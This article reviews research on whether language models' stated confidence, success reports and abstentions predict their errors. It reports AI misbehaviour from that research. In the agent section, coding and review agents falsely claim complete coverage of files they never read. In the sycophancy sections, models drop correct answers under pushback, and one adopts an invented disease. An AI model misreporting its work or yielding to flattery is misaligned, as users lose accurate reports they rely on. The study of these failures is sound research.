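Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and readability. It did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. The model being tested also gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions built on a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist.

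Yet the model's behaviour did contain information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. When Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to the same question and measured how well the answers agreed, the AUROC rose to 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics.

Larger models show saturation too. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose simulated patients and rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Every model rated its leading diagnosis 4 or 5 in at least 95% of conversations. But on cases adapted from US medical licensing questions, the leading diagnosis was correct only 20% of the time for Mistral-7B, the weakest model, and 60% for Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest. Even if every correct diagnosis got a high rating, about 40% to 80% of the high ratings must have been for wrong diagnoses, depending on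 the model.

For six of the models, Manoranjan and colleagues also calculated the probability each model assigned to its leading diagnosis. The average rating was 4.6 for the fifth of cases with the lowest probability and 4.9 for the fifth with the highest, so a patient who sees only the ratings would miss nearly all of the difference in probability. These averages don't show how often the ratings were wrong, because they compare one confidence signal with another.

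A rating of 5 still meant more than a 4. When the patient expressed vague doubt three times without offering new information, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 42% of the leading diagnoses it had rated 5 and 82% of those it had rated lower. All nine models dropped diagnoses rated 5 less often than those rated lower, although Llama-3.1-8B abandoned even its top-rated diagnoses 94% of the time. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B correctly diagnosed a glass worker with silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling dust, and rated the diagnosis 5. The patient then pleaded for it to be "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. Two replies later, Gemma rated Vorliera syndrome 5 and silicosis 2.

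Models are most overconfident on hard questions, because their accuracy falls while their stated confidence barely drops. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with up to ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The probabilities they assigned to their own answers were much lower than the confidence they stated. On four easier tests, the gap between these probabilities and stated confidence was small or mixed, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated.

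With one version of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a usable confidence number for almost none of its answers on three of the five tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee warn that averaging over prompts would have hidden this. A published error rate for high-confidence reports can therefore leave out many answers for which the model gave no usable number.

Confidence reports can be useful even when most are near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang's six models and Apple's model all gave mostly high numbers, but only the six models' reports separated right from wrong answers fairly well.

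### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often limit the length of this reasoning. Researchers have reported that longer reasoning can make a model's statements of confidence better or worse, depending on whether the extra steps help it reach the right answer.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

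The two results may come from the same tendency. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If Mei's figures are percentage points, confidence on GPQA would then have risen by about 5 points, and calibration would have improved only because accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. This makes sense, since a model can solve a physics problem by reasoning longer, but if it never learned a date, longer reasoning can only make its guess look better supported.

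Mei and colleagues found a related pattern across five sets of questions. The lower a model's accuracy on a set, the worse its calibration, and for three of the four models they compared, the relationship was almost perfectly linear. This would be expected if stated confidence stays roughly the same while accuracy varies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted its confidence to the difficulty better than the other models.

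A newer model gives a more favourable result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, standard and high effort, and it scored 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121. Accuracy was almost the same at all three levels (75% to 77%), and so was ECE, so the improvement from low to standard effort probably came from the model telling right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The scores varied too much between runs for the small difference between standard and high effort to show a real effect.

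Nel's conclusion that reasoning makes calibration worse is poorly supported. It is based on GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting having the worst ECE of the five models, but that ECE was calculated with the same mix-up between "probability of yes" and "confidence in my answer". If we instead compare average confidence in the chosen answer with accuracy, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by 15 points, slightly less than Qwen3 (16 points) and more than Claude Opus 4.5 (5 points). The five models also come from different companies, so even a correct ECE couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The GPT-5 test is better evidence because it varies only the effort setting.

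A model's calibration may depend more on what it reasons about than on how long it reasons. Mei and colleagues gave a model's first answer and reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked it to look for flaws. In one example, o3-mini or a similar model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. It answered "1961" with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. On review, the model wrote that the reasoning relied on biographical guesswork and lowered its confidence to 20%. These reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

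### Agents that report success

When an agent reports that a task is "done", that is its equivalent of "99% sure", and several studies have checked how often such reports are correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. After an agent finished changing the code, a second agent built on the same model reviewed the changes and estimated the probability that they solved the task. The reviewer could read the code but not run the tests.

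| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks per model, none of these AUROCs is clearly better than chance. High predictions were wrong most of the time and nearly useless for distinguishing successful tasks from failed ones. Across all the ways Kaddour and colleagues asked for predictions, 62% of those for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

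Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Their agreement mostly reflected a shared bias.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the share of failed tasks that got a prediction of 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would discard the new data and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, predictions fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so the new prompt made it less confident but no better at telling them apart. The other two models' predictions fell more for bad work, but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

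These predictions came from a reviewer asked for a number, but in ordinary use people see the agent's own final report. In a study of file reviews, Smyth and colleagues collected 1,140 such reports from twelve agents, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen just one line that appeared only in that file. Even so, only 366 reviews covered every file. In the other 774, the agent falsely claimed full coverage 409 times, didn't mention the gap 213 times and admitted it 152 times.

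If we treat every report that admitted no gap as a claim to have covered everything, these counts give 988 high reports, of which 622 (63%) were false. The true rate could be slightly higher, because this calculation assumes that no agent reported a gap after covering every file.

| Agent | Reviews that covered every file | Reports without an admission | Share of those that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
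| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 87 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 75 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 of 100 | 97 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 100 | 87 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 100 | 92 | 80% |

Before reading a report, a user who knew these results would expect a 32% chance that the agent had covered every file. If the report mentions no gap, the chance rises to at most 37%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so such a report is even weaker evidence than Gemma's "yes" on trivia. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

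Reviews that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for reviews that did cover every file. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that still missed files, depending on the model, did not disclose that they were incomplete.

These rates apply to demanding reviews that Smyth and colleagues designed to cause the problem, since simpler sets of files didn't reliably cause it. An agent that fixes a typo and says "done" is presumably right far more often. But users are most likely to rely on a report without checking the work when the task is long and tedious.

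### Are admissions of failure more reliable?

There is little evidence on this. All 152 admissions that Smyth and colleagues counted were true because they looked for admissions only in incomplete reviews. To know how much an admission should count, we would also need to know how often agents report a gap that isn't there. Agents admitted a gap in 20% of the incomplete reviews. If they also did so in 1% of the complete ones, an admission would count 20 to 1 in favour of a real gap, but at 10% it would count only 2 to 1.

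The planted defects offer some indirect support for the assumption that agents rarely invent gaps. Reviews with an admission missed 77% of the defects, more than any other group. But part of that difference comes from a set of mathematical proofs in which admissions were common and the defects were unusually hard to spot.

Kaddour and colleagues found that doubt expressed partway through a task deserves much less trust. They asked models to estimate a coding agent's chance of success when it was a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its task. Confidence fell as the work went on, and Claude Opus 4.5's average prediction dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. But confidence fell in both successful and unsuccessful runs, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones (46 points, against 38). At the three-quarter mark, only Gemini's predictions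 somewhat distinguished successful runs from unsuccessful ones, with an AUROC of 0.64.

Among low-confidence reports, we should expect admissions about the work itself to be more reliable than general doubts, though none of these studies has measured the difference directly. An agent that admits to skipping a file is describing something it did, and its context already contains a record of which files it opened. If it instead doubts that its code will work, it is predicting the results of tests it hasn't seen.

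Benchmarks that let agents give up would be a good place to measure how often models are wrong when they report success or failure. In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a web agent can end a run by declaring "DONE" or "FAIL", and a script then checks the state of the website to see whether the agent completed the task. Comparing each declaration with the script's result would give the error rates of both kinds of report on the same set of tasks.

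## How often are models wrong when they say they are unsure?

In recent tests, between about a third and more than 80% of the answers that models doubted were wrong. The error rate for trivia answers that Gemma rejected was near the top of that range. Three newer models were near the bottom on true/false questions they declined to answer, since they mostly got them right when they had to choose. Much of the difference depends on what caused the doubt. A model may hesitate because it lacks evidence, but it may also hesitate because the prompt offered an "Unknown" option or because a user objected.

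### Doubt when the evidence runs out

The clearest support for trusting a model that says it is unsure comes from puzzles that control what the model can know. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) gave 450 of these puzzles to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and the model is asked whether it is in the yellow one. The answer is yes if the story rules out both other cases, but nobody can tell if it rules out only the black one. The story gave enough information to answer the question in 150 puzzles and too little in the other 300.

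The model could express doubt by hedging ("might" instead of "is"), answering "I don't know", or giving a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It consistently expressed certainty when the story settled the question. When the story left the question open, it still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it could hedge, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score.

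| How the model reported | Certain when the question was open | A certain report counts | A doubtful report counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words | 14% | 7 to 1 for "settled" | at least 40 to 1 for "open" |
| By answering or abstaining | 27% | 3.7 to 1 for "settled" | at least 35 to 1 for "open" |
| With a score | 80% | 1.25 to 1 for "settled" | at least 10 to 1 for "open" |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. The final column is based on the assumption that the model expressed doubt on none of the 150 settled puzzles. If so, its true rate of needless doubt is probably below 2%. The model expressed doubt almost entirely on open puzzles, so its doubt is a good sign that a puzzle is open. Its certainty is harder to interpret because it gave a score of 5 roughly 390 times, and about 240 of those were for puzzles that nobody could solve.

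Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They broke its internal activity into separate features and measured how strongly each one pushed the next word towards certainty or doubt. In puzzles where the model had correctly expressed doubt, switching off the 20 features most responsible for doubt reduced the share of doubtful replies from 99% to 0%. Switching off the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect on replies that expressed certainty. Certainty seems to be the model's default, which a small set of features has to override. If so, the model may express certainty either because the evidence was sufficient or because the override failed.

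These results come from one small model tested without step-by-step reasoning, so the mechanism may not apply to larger ones. The puzzles also test whether doubt is justified, not whether the answer is wrong. If two possible answers remain and the model guesses yellow, its doubt is justified, but the guess will be right about half the time.

### Low numbers that are still too high

A model can correctly doubt an answer but still be too confident in it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and in judging whether ready-made answers were hallucinations. On science trivia and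 reading comprehension, which were easy for the models, all but the smallest were underconfident.

Those question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a set of questions that differ in little besides difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability for any guess. Guessing within a year is hard, while guessing within 20 years is easy, especially if the person is already 80.

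| Margin allowed | Average confidence | Actual chance of being right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | 24.6 points too high |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | 11.5 points too low |

Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation. Making a question harder lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the model detects the difficulty. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will stay closer to the middle of the scale than accuracy does. A model that always reported 60% confidence would be far too confident on the hardest items and not confident enough on the easiest, without leaning towards optimism or pessimism.

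Between the easiest and hardest LifeEval items, the chance of being right fell by 82 points, but confidence fell by only 46. If confidence fell in proportion to the chance of being right, it was too high on items where that chance was below about 66% and too low on the rest.

The size of the effect varied widely between models. The paper measures it with a coefficient that would be about 0 if confidence fully adjusted for difficulty and about 1 if it didn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1, with an average confidence of 80% on a task where even perfect guesses would be right only 57% of the time. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also found that Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o adjusted their confidence for difficulty less than people do.

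LifeEval therefore counts against the claim that low confidence is more trustworthy, if "trustworthy" means that stated confidence matches accuracy. The match was worse on the items where models were least confident, because they still doubted their answers too little. Readers would have been right to distrust a "34%" on the hardest items, since accuracy was even lower. The invented model Expert had the opposite problem, since its "30%" answers were right 60% of the time.

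However, we can't use these averages to convert a stated confidence into an error rate. They group the items by difficulty, and the 34.2% combines low reports from some models with much higher ones from others. To learn how often answers marked "34%" are wrong, we would have to group the answers by stated confidence.

The study also leaves out some of the most natural reports of doubt. In 54 cases, a model gave a reply such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of the required answer and number. The plan had no rule for scoring these replies, so the researchers dropped them. They also kept only questions that every model had answered successfully, so a single hedge could remove a question for all 11 models. Fifty-four replies are too few to change the averages much, but they are the ones that would have shown whether models are wrong more often when they express doubt spontaneously.

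### Making the model answer anyway

In a forced-answer test, researchers take the questions on which a model abstained, remove the option to abstain, and ask again. If the forced answers are no better than guesses, the model was right to abstain. If they are as accurate as its other answers, its abstentions did not predict which questions it would get wrong.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic questions, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. Every question had a definite answer, and the models got 79.4% right on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell to 59.5%. The researchers call this abstention inflation.

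The models chose the third option nearly as often when it was labeled "Triangular" or "Cerulean", with a difference of at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth from the premises and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Forced to choose between true and false, the models were right on 66.1% of the questions they had declined to answer. Part of that is luck, because a coin would get 50%. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Then

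forced accuracy = share known + ½ × (1 − share known)

so the share known is 2 × 0.661 − 1, or about 32%. The same correction turns the baseline accuracy of 79.4% into about 59% known. The models knew less about the questions they declined than about the whole set, but they still knew roughly a third of the answers.

Out of 1,000 typical questions, the published averages imply the following split:

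| With "Unknown" on offer, the model | Right without that option | Wrong without it | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "Unknown" | 228 | 117 | 345 | 66% |
| Gave an answer | 566 | 89 | 655 | 86% |
| All | 794 | 206 | 1,000 | 79% |

A model was about twice as likely to choose "Unknown" on a question it would get wrong as on one it would get right. Abstaining was therefore weak evidence of error, especially compared with Gemma's "no", which had a likelihood ratio of about 16 to 1.

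But true/false questions limit how strong that evidence can be. A model that abstained on exactly the questions it would have to guess would still get half of them right if forced to answer. With the same baseline accuracy, its abstentions would be only 3.9-to-1 evidence of an error. The real models' abstentions were 2-to-1 evidence, which is well short of this ideal, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with Gemma suggests.

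The correction for guessing also relies on the strong assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A forced-answer accuracy of 66% could mean either that the model knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest, or that it was about 66% sure of every one. In the second case, abstaining would be reasonable, at least where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

On one of the two question sets, GPT-5.4-nano seems to have usually been right to say it was unsure. It got 61.9% of the questions right at baseline and chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time. Ling and colleagues call this the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, because the model declined more questions than it had previously got right. But on true/false questions, a score of 61.9% means that it knew only about 24% of the answers and guessed the other 76%. When forced to answer the questions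 it had declined, it got 52.5% right, which is indistinguishable from chance. The evidence that models overstate their uncertainty comes from the other models and question sets, where accuracy on declined questions reached 83.4%.

The evidence from the models' written reasoning is also mixed. A separate classifier labelled 40.6% of the reasoning on declined questions as pointing to the right answer, which the paper takes as a sign that the model had the answer and then overrode it. But 37.4% pointed to the wrong answer, so the reasoning favoured the right answer only slightly more often than the wrong one.

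### Why multiple-choice questions were barely affected

Adding an "Unknown" option to ordinary four-option questions had almost no effect. The models chose it at most 7.4% of the time on any question set, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average.

Abstention hardly changed when the researchers relabelled the true/false answer options as A, B and C, so the layout doesn't explain it. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5.4-nano got only about half of a set of hard multiple-choice logic questions right but chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% of them.

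The most likely explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that "Unknown" means something different in the two kinds of question. In a logic exercise, the statements may neither prove nor disprove a conclusion, so "Unknown" can be the correct answer. Both original logic sets include such items, and the models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of them. In a four-option question, one of the options is normally right. The model can compare them and pick the best, and "Unknown" would report the model's own uncertainty.

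The models' explanations fit this reading. When the models were asked why they had chosen "Unknown" on the true/false questions, their responses attributed the choice to the question rather than to their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. If this reading is right, many of these abstentions were wrong answers about the logic rather than reports of doubt. It therefore helps to check whether an "Unknown" option means "I can't tell" or "the evidence doesn't settle it".

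### Abstaining on most of a test

Some models often abstain on multiple-choice questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 questions based on findings from Arctic research papers. Each question had four options plus "I abstain from answering", and there were two versions of it. In the first, one of the four options was correct. The second replaced that option with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only right response. Eight models answered each version three times.

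| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Right when it answered, correct option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
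| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's published scores and is approximate.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false, because a valid option was available. That is a fair way to score the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model's doubt was mistaken. A model can have good reason to be unsure if it can't recognise the correct option, and these questions were hard. Sol answered nearly all of them and got only 58% right.

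Nobody ran a forced-answer test here, so we don't know how Astra would have done on the questions it declined. It answered only 37% of the questions and got about 34% of the full set right. If it could have matched Sol's 58% overall, it would have been right on roughly 37% of the questions it declined. Most of its doubts would then have been justified, but it would also have withheld many correct answers. Astra's high accuracy on the questions it answered suggests that it chose them well.

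Abstention was much less useful for detecting that the correct option was missing. Astra abstained on 74.1% of questions without a valid option and 63.0% of those with one, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Sol's ratio was about 10 to 1, as we would expect from a model that almost never abstains. But that ratio is based on about a dozen abstentions when no option was valid and a single abstention when one was, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

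The questions may contain errors, because language models wrote and checked them and no expert in Arctic science reviewed a sample. Some abstentions counted as "false" could be sensible reactions to a flawed question.

### Caution unrelated to the answer

Some cautious language is unrelated to the answer it accompanies. ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" whatever the user asks, so the notice is equally likely to appear with a right or a wrong answer (a likelihood ratio of 1).

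Refusals also need to be separated from doubt. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes between abstaining because confidence is too low, refusing because a policy rules out the answer, and answering partially because only partial information is available. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may know how to do it. Counting that refusal as a report of low confidence would make doubt look less accurate than it is.

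Even a numerical confidence rating can reflect something other than the chance of error. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that asking models to answer as an expert or a layperson changed their stated confidence but not their accuracy. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models state their confidence in an answer and later decide whether to give that answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A low rating may therefore predict whether a model will withhold an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is wrong.

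### Doubt after a user pushes back

A user's objection can also lead a model to express doubt. If someone replies "I think that's wrong" and the model backs down, the change may reflect the objection more than any weakness in the answer.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, because an objection can be evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how much is reasonable. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it the answer and accuracy of another model. The other model was fictitious, so they could set both. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options.

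Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, which lowers the probability to about 73%. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence changed on average by about 2.6 times the correct amount when its first answer was hidden, and by 2.0 times when the answer was visible. After agreement, its confidence rose by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. The adviser was another model rather than a user, but the result shows that a report of low confidence can exaggerate the evidence for doubt.

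Backing down rarely helps when the objection contains no evidence. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that a bare challenge made several open-weight models abandon right answers but almost never led them to correct wrong ones. The models switched to a different answer when the user's message supplied one, whether or not it was true. For 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Asking several more times fixed two of the 81. The model's stated confidence also fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed level or improved.

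Backing down under pushback is some evidence that a model was undecided to begin with. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 240 short moral dilemmas and compared each reply to pushback with a reply to the same conversation without it. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 5's reversal rate rose by 92 percentage points on dilemmas where its own answers had been split, and by 17.5 points on dilemmas it had answered the same way 21 times in a row.

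But most of the dilemmas were of the second kind, and these accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that this opinion swayed most. So although a reversal is much more likely when a model is undecided, many reversals come from cases where it wasn't, because those cases are more common. Claude Opus 5 didn't move in either case. The wording also mattered. GPT-5 mini often gave way to a stated opinion but seldom to a mild challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed more by the challenge. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so these reversals can't be scored as right or wrong.

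On medical questions, which have right answers, *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 32B yielded to pushback 52.3% of the time overall and 48.9% of the time when its earlier answers had been completely consistent. Yielding was therefore a very weak sign that this model had been uncertain beforehand.

High confidence stated after pushback also deserves suspicion. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that in 23.7% of conversations where confidence rose after a critical follow-up, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

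Repeated questioning can even reverse which report is more informative. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B the same trivia questions twice, then gave it the chance to abstain. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times and 62% of those it had got right both times. Abstaining was therefore weak evidence of an error, since the model was only 1.5 times as likely to abstain on questions it had got wrong. It still answered 38% of the questions it had got right and 6% of those it had got wrong, so a decision to answer was stronger evidence that the answer was right, by a ratio of about 6 to 1.

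## If doubtful answers are set aside, how reliable are the rest?

Setting aside the answers a model doubts usually makes the rest more reliable, but it can't remove errors the model was confident about. Discarding the trivia answers that Gemma rejected cuts the error rate only from 24.5% to about 18%. Better confidence scores and stricter thresholds can lower it further. In recent tests of open-weight models, between about 4% and more than 40% of the answers that passed a filter were wrong, depending on the model, the questions and how many answers the user was willing to discard.

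### Choosing a threshold

A user can filter a model's answers by giving each one a confidence score and keeping those that reach a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of answers kept. Selective risk is the error rate among them, which the user can measure if the correct answers are known. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it lowers selective risk only if the answers removed are wrong more often than those that remain.

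A score with few distinct values allows few thresholds. With a yes/no self-check, you can keep only the "yes" answers or keep everything. A percentage can be almost as limiting. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, so even the strictest threshold keeps all of those, and someone who wanted only the best 20% couldn't identify them. Picking at random among the tied answers would keep fewer of them without making them any more reliable on average.

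Errors at top confidence limit how far risk can fall. If n is the number of answers at a given confidence value and e is the share of them that are wrong, then at any threshold

Selective risk = Σ (n × e) ÷ Σ n

where the sums cover the values that pass. This is a weighted average of the error rates, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. For the invented model Inflated, that floor is 10%.

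A confidence score with thousands of distinct values sets a less rigid lower limit on the error rate. If the top-ranked answer is wrong, every threshold that keeps any answers keeps that one too, and the user has to accept nine right answers with it to bring the error rate down to 10%.

### What a better score can do

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether a self-check gives a better confidence score than the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. Five small open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Each model then judged its own answer true or false, and the probability it gave to "True" was its confidence score. The table shows the results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained the most from the self-check.

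| Qwen-7B | Average probability | Self-check | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: error at 80% coverage | 36.9% | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| ARC-Challenge: error at 50% coverage | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| ARC-Challenge: coverage at 10% error | 0.9% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA: error at 80% coverage | 44.4% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| TruthfulQA: error at 50% coverage | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |
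| TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error | 0.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% |

ARC-Challenge is a set of 1,172 school science questions. A user who could tolerate a 10% error rate could keep only about 10 answers using average probability as the score, but more than 500 using the self-check.

Average probability and the self-check ranked the same answers, 39.8% of which were wrong. Average probability ranked right answers above wrong ones barely more often than chance (AUROC 0.555), while the self-check did so 89% of the time. Setting aside the 20% of answers that the self-check ranked lowest left an error rate of 27.1%. This is close to the best possible rate of 24.8%, which would require every discarded answer to be wrong.

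Part of the gain came from a weak baseline. Total probability, which adds up the log probabilities instead of averaging them, needs no second query to the model and had a lower error rate than the self-check at 80% coverage. It also picks different answers, some of which must be better, because its 23.5% error rate is below the 24.8% that a perfect filter could reach with the original answers.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the self-check helped only modestly, and a user who needed 90% accuracy could keep almost none of the answers. Phalod suggests that a self-check may catch shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood, though the experiment doesn't test this. The explanation fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models often repeat a mistake when they answer the same question again.

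For the smallest model, TinyLlama, filtering by self-check raised the error rate, because low confidence was a weak sign that an answer was right. The model got 73.5% of all the TruthfulQA questions wrong, and 81.6% of the half it was most confident about.

The self-check improved the ranking but worsened calibration. On ARC-Challenge, it raised Qwen-7B's expected calibration error from 0.17 to 0.24, so a user would have to check some answers first to find a suitable threshold.

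### Training a model to abstain

Instead of filtering a model's answers, developers can train it to say "I don't know". To compare the two approaches fairly, they have to adjust the filter until it answers as many questions as the trained model, and then compare error rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%.

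At matched coverage, a method can have a lower error rate only because it gives better answers or because it withholds the right ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two exactly:

Selective risk = r₀ ÷ c − A − [(1 − c) ÷ c] × W

Here c is coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate with no abstention. A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. W is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

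They applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards abstaining less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. They compared it with a filter based on semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. When both methods answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions with Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL had an error rate of 16.2% and the filter 22.1%. The two were almost equally good at choosing which questions to withhold. The starting model had got 86% of TruthRL's withheld questions wrong and 87% of the filter's, so nearly all of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers to the remaining questions.

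The same held on average across three models and three sets of factual questions. The starting model was wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL withheld, 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy, and 59.5% of those withheld by a filter based on average word probability. Comparing TruthRL with only the weaker filter would have made abstention training look much better at selecting which questions to withhold.

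Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer accurately and afterwards filtered their answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. When this combination answered the same share of questions as each of three versions of TruthRL, it had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. It also let users choose how many questions the model answered, while changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining moved the share of questions answered by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

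Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a larger advantage for filtering. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge 8,000 of the original model's answers, then used it as a filter. On TriviaQA, averaged over a lenient and a strict threshold, the share of answers kept rose from 20.2% with the original model's self-check to 30.9% with the trained filter, while the error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The lower error rate therefore can't be explained by the trained filter keeping fewer answers. At the lenient threshold, the self-check kept 40% of answers with an error rate of 23.0%, and the trained filter kept 41% with an error rate of 16.2%.

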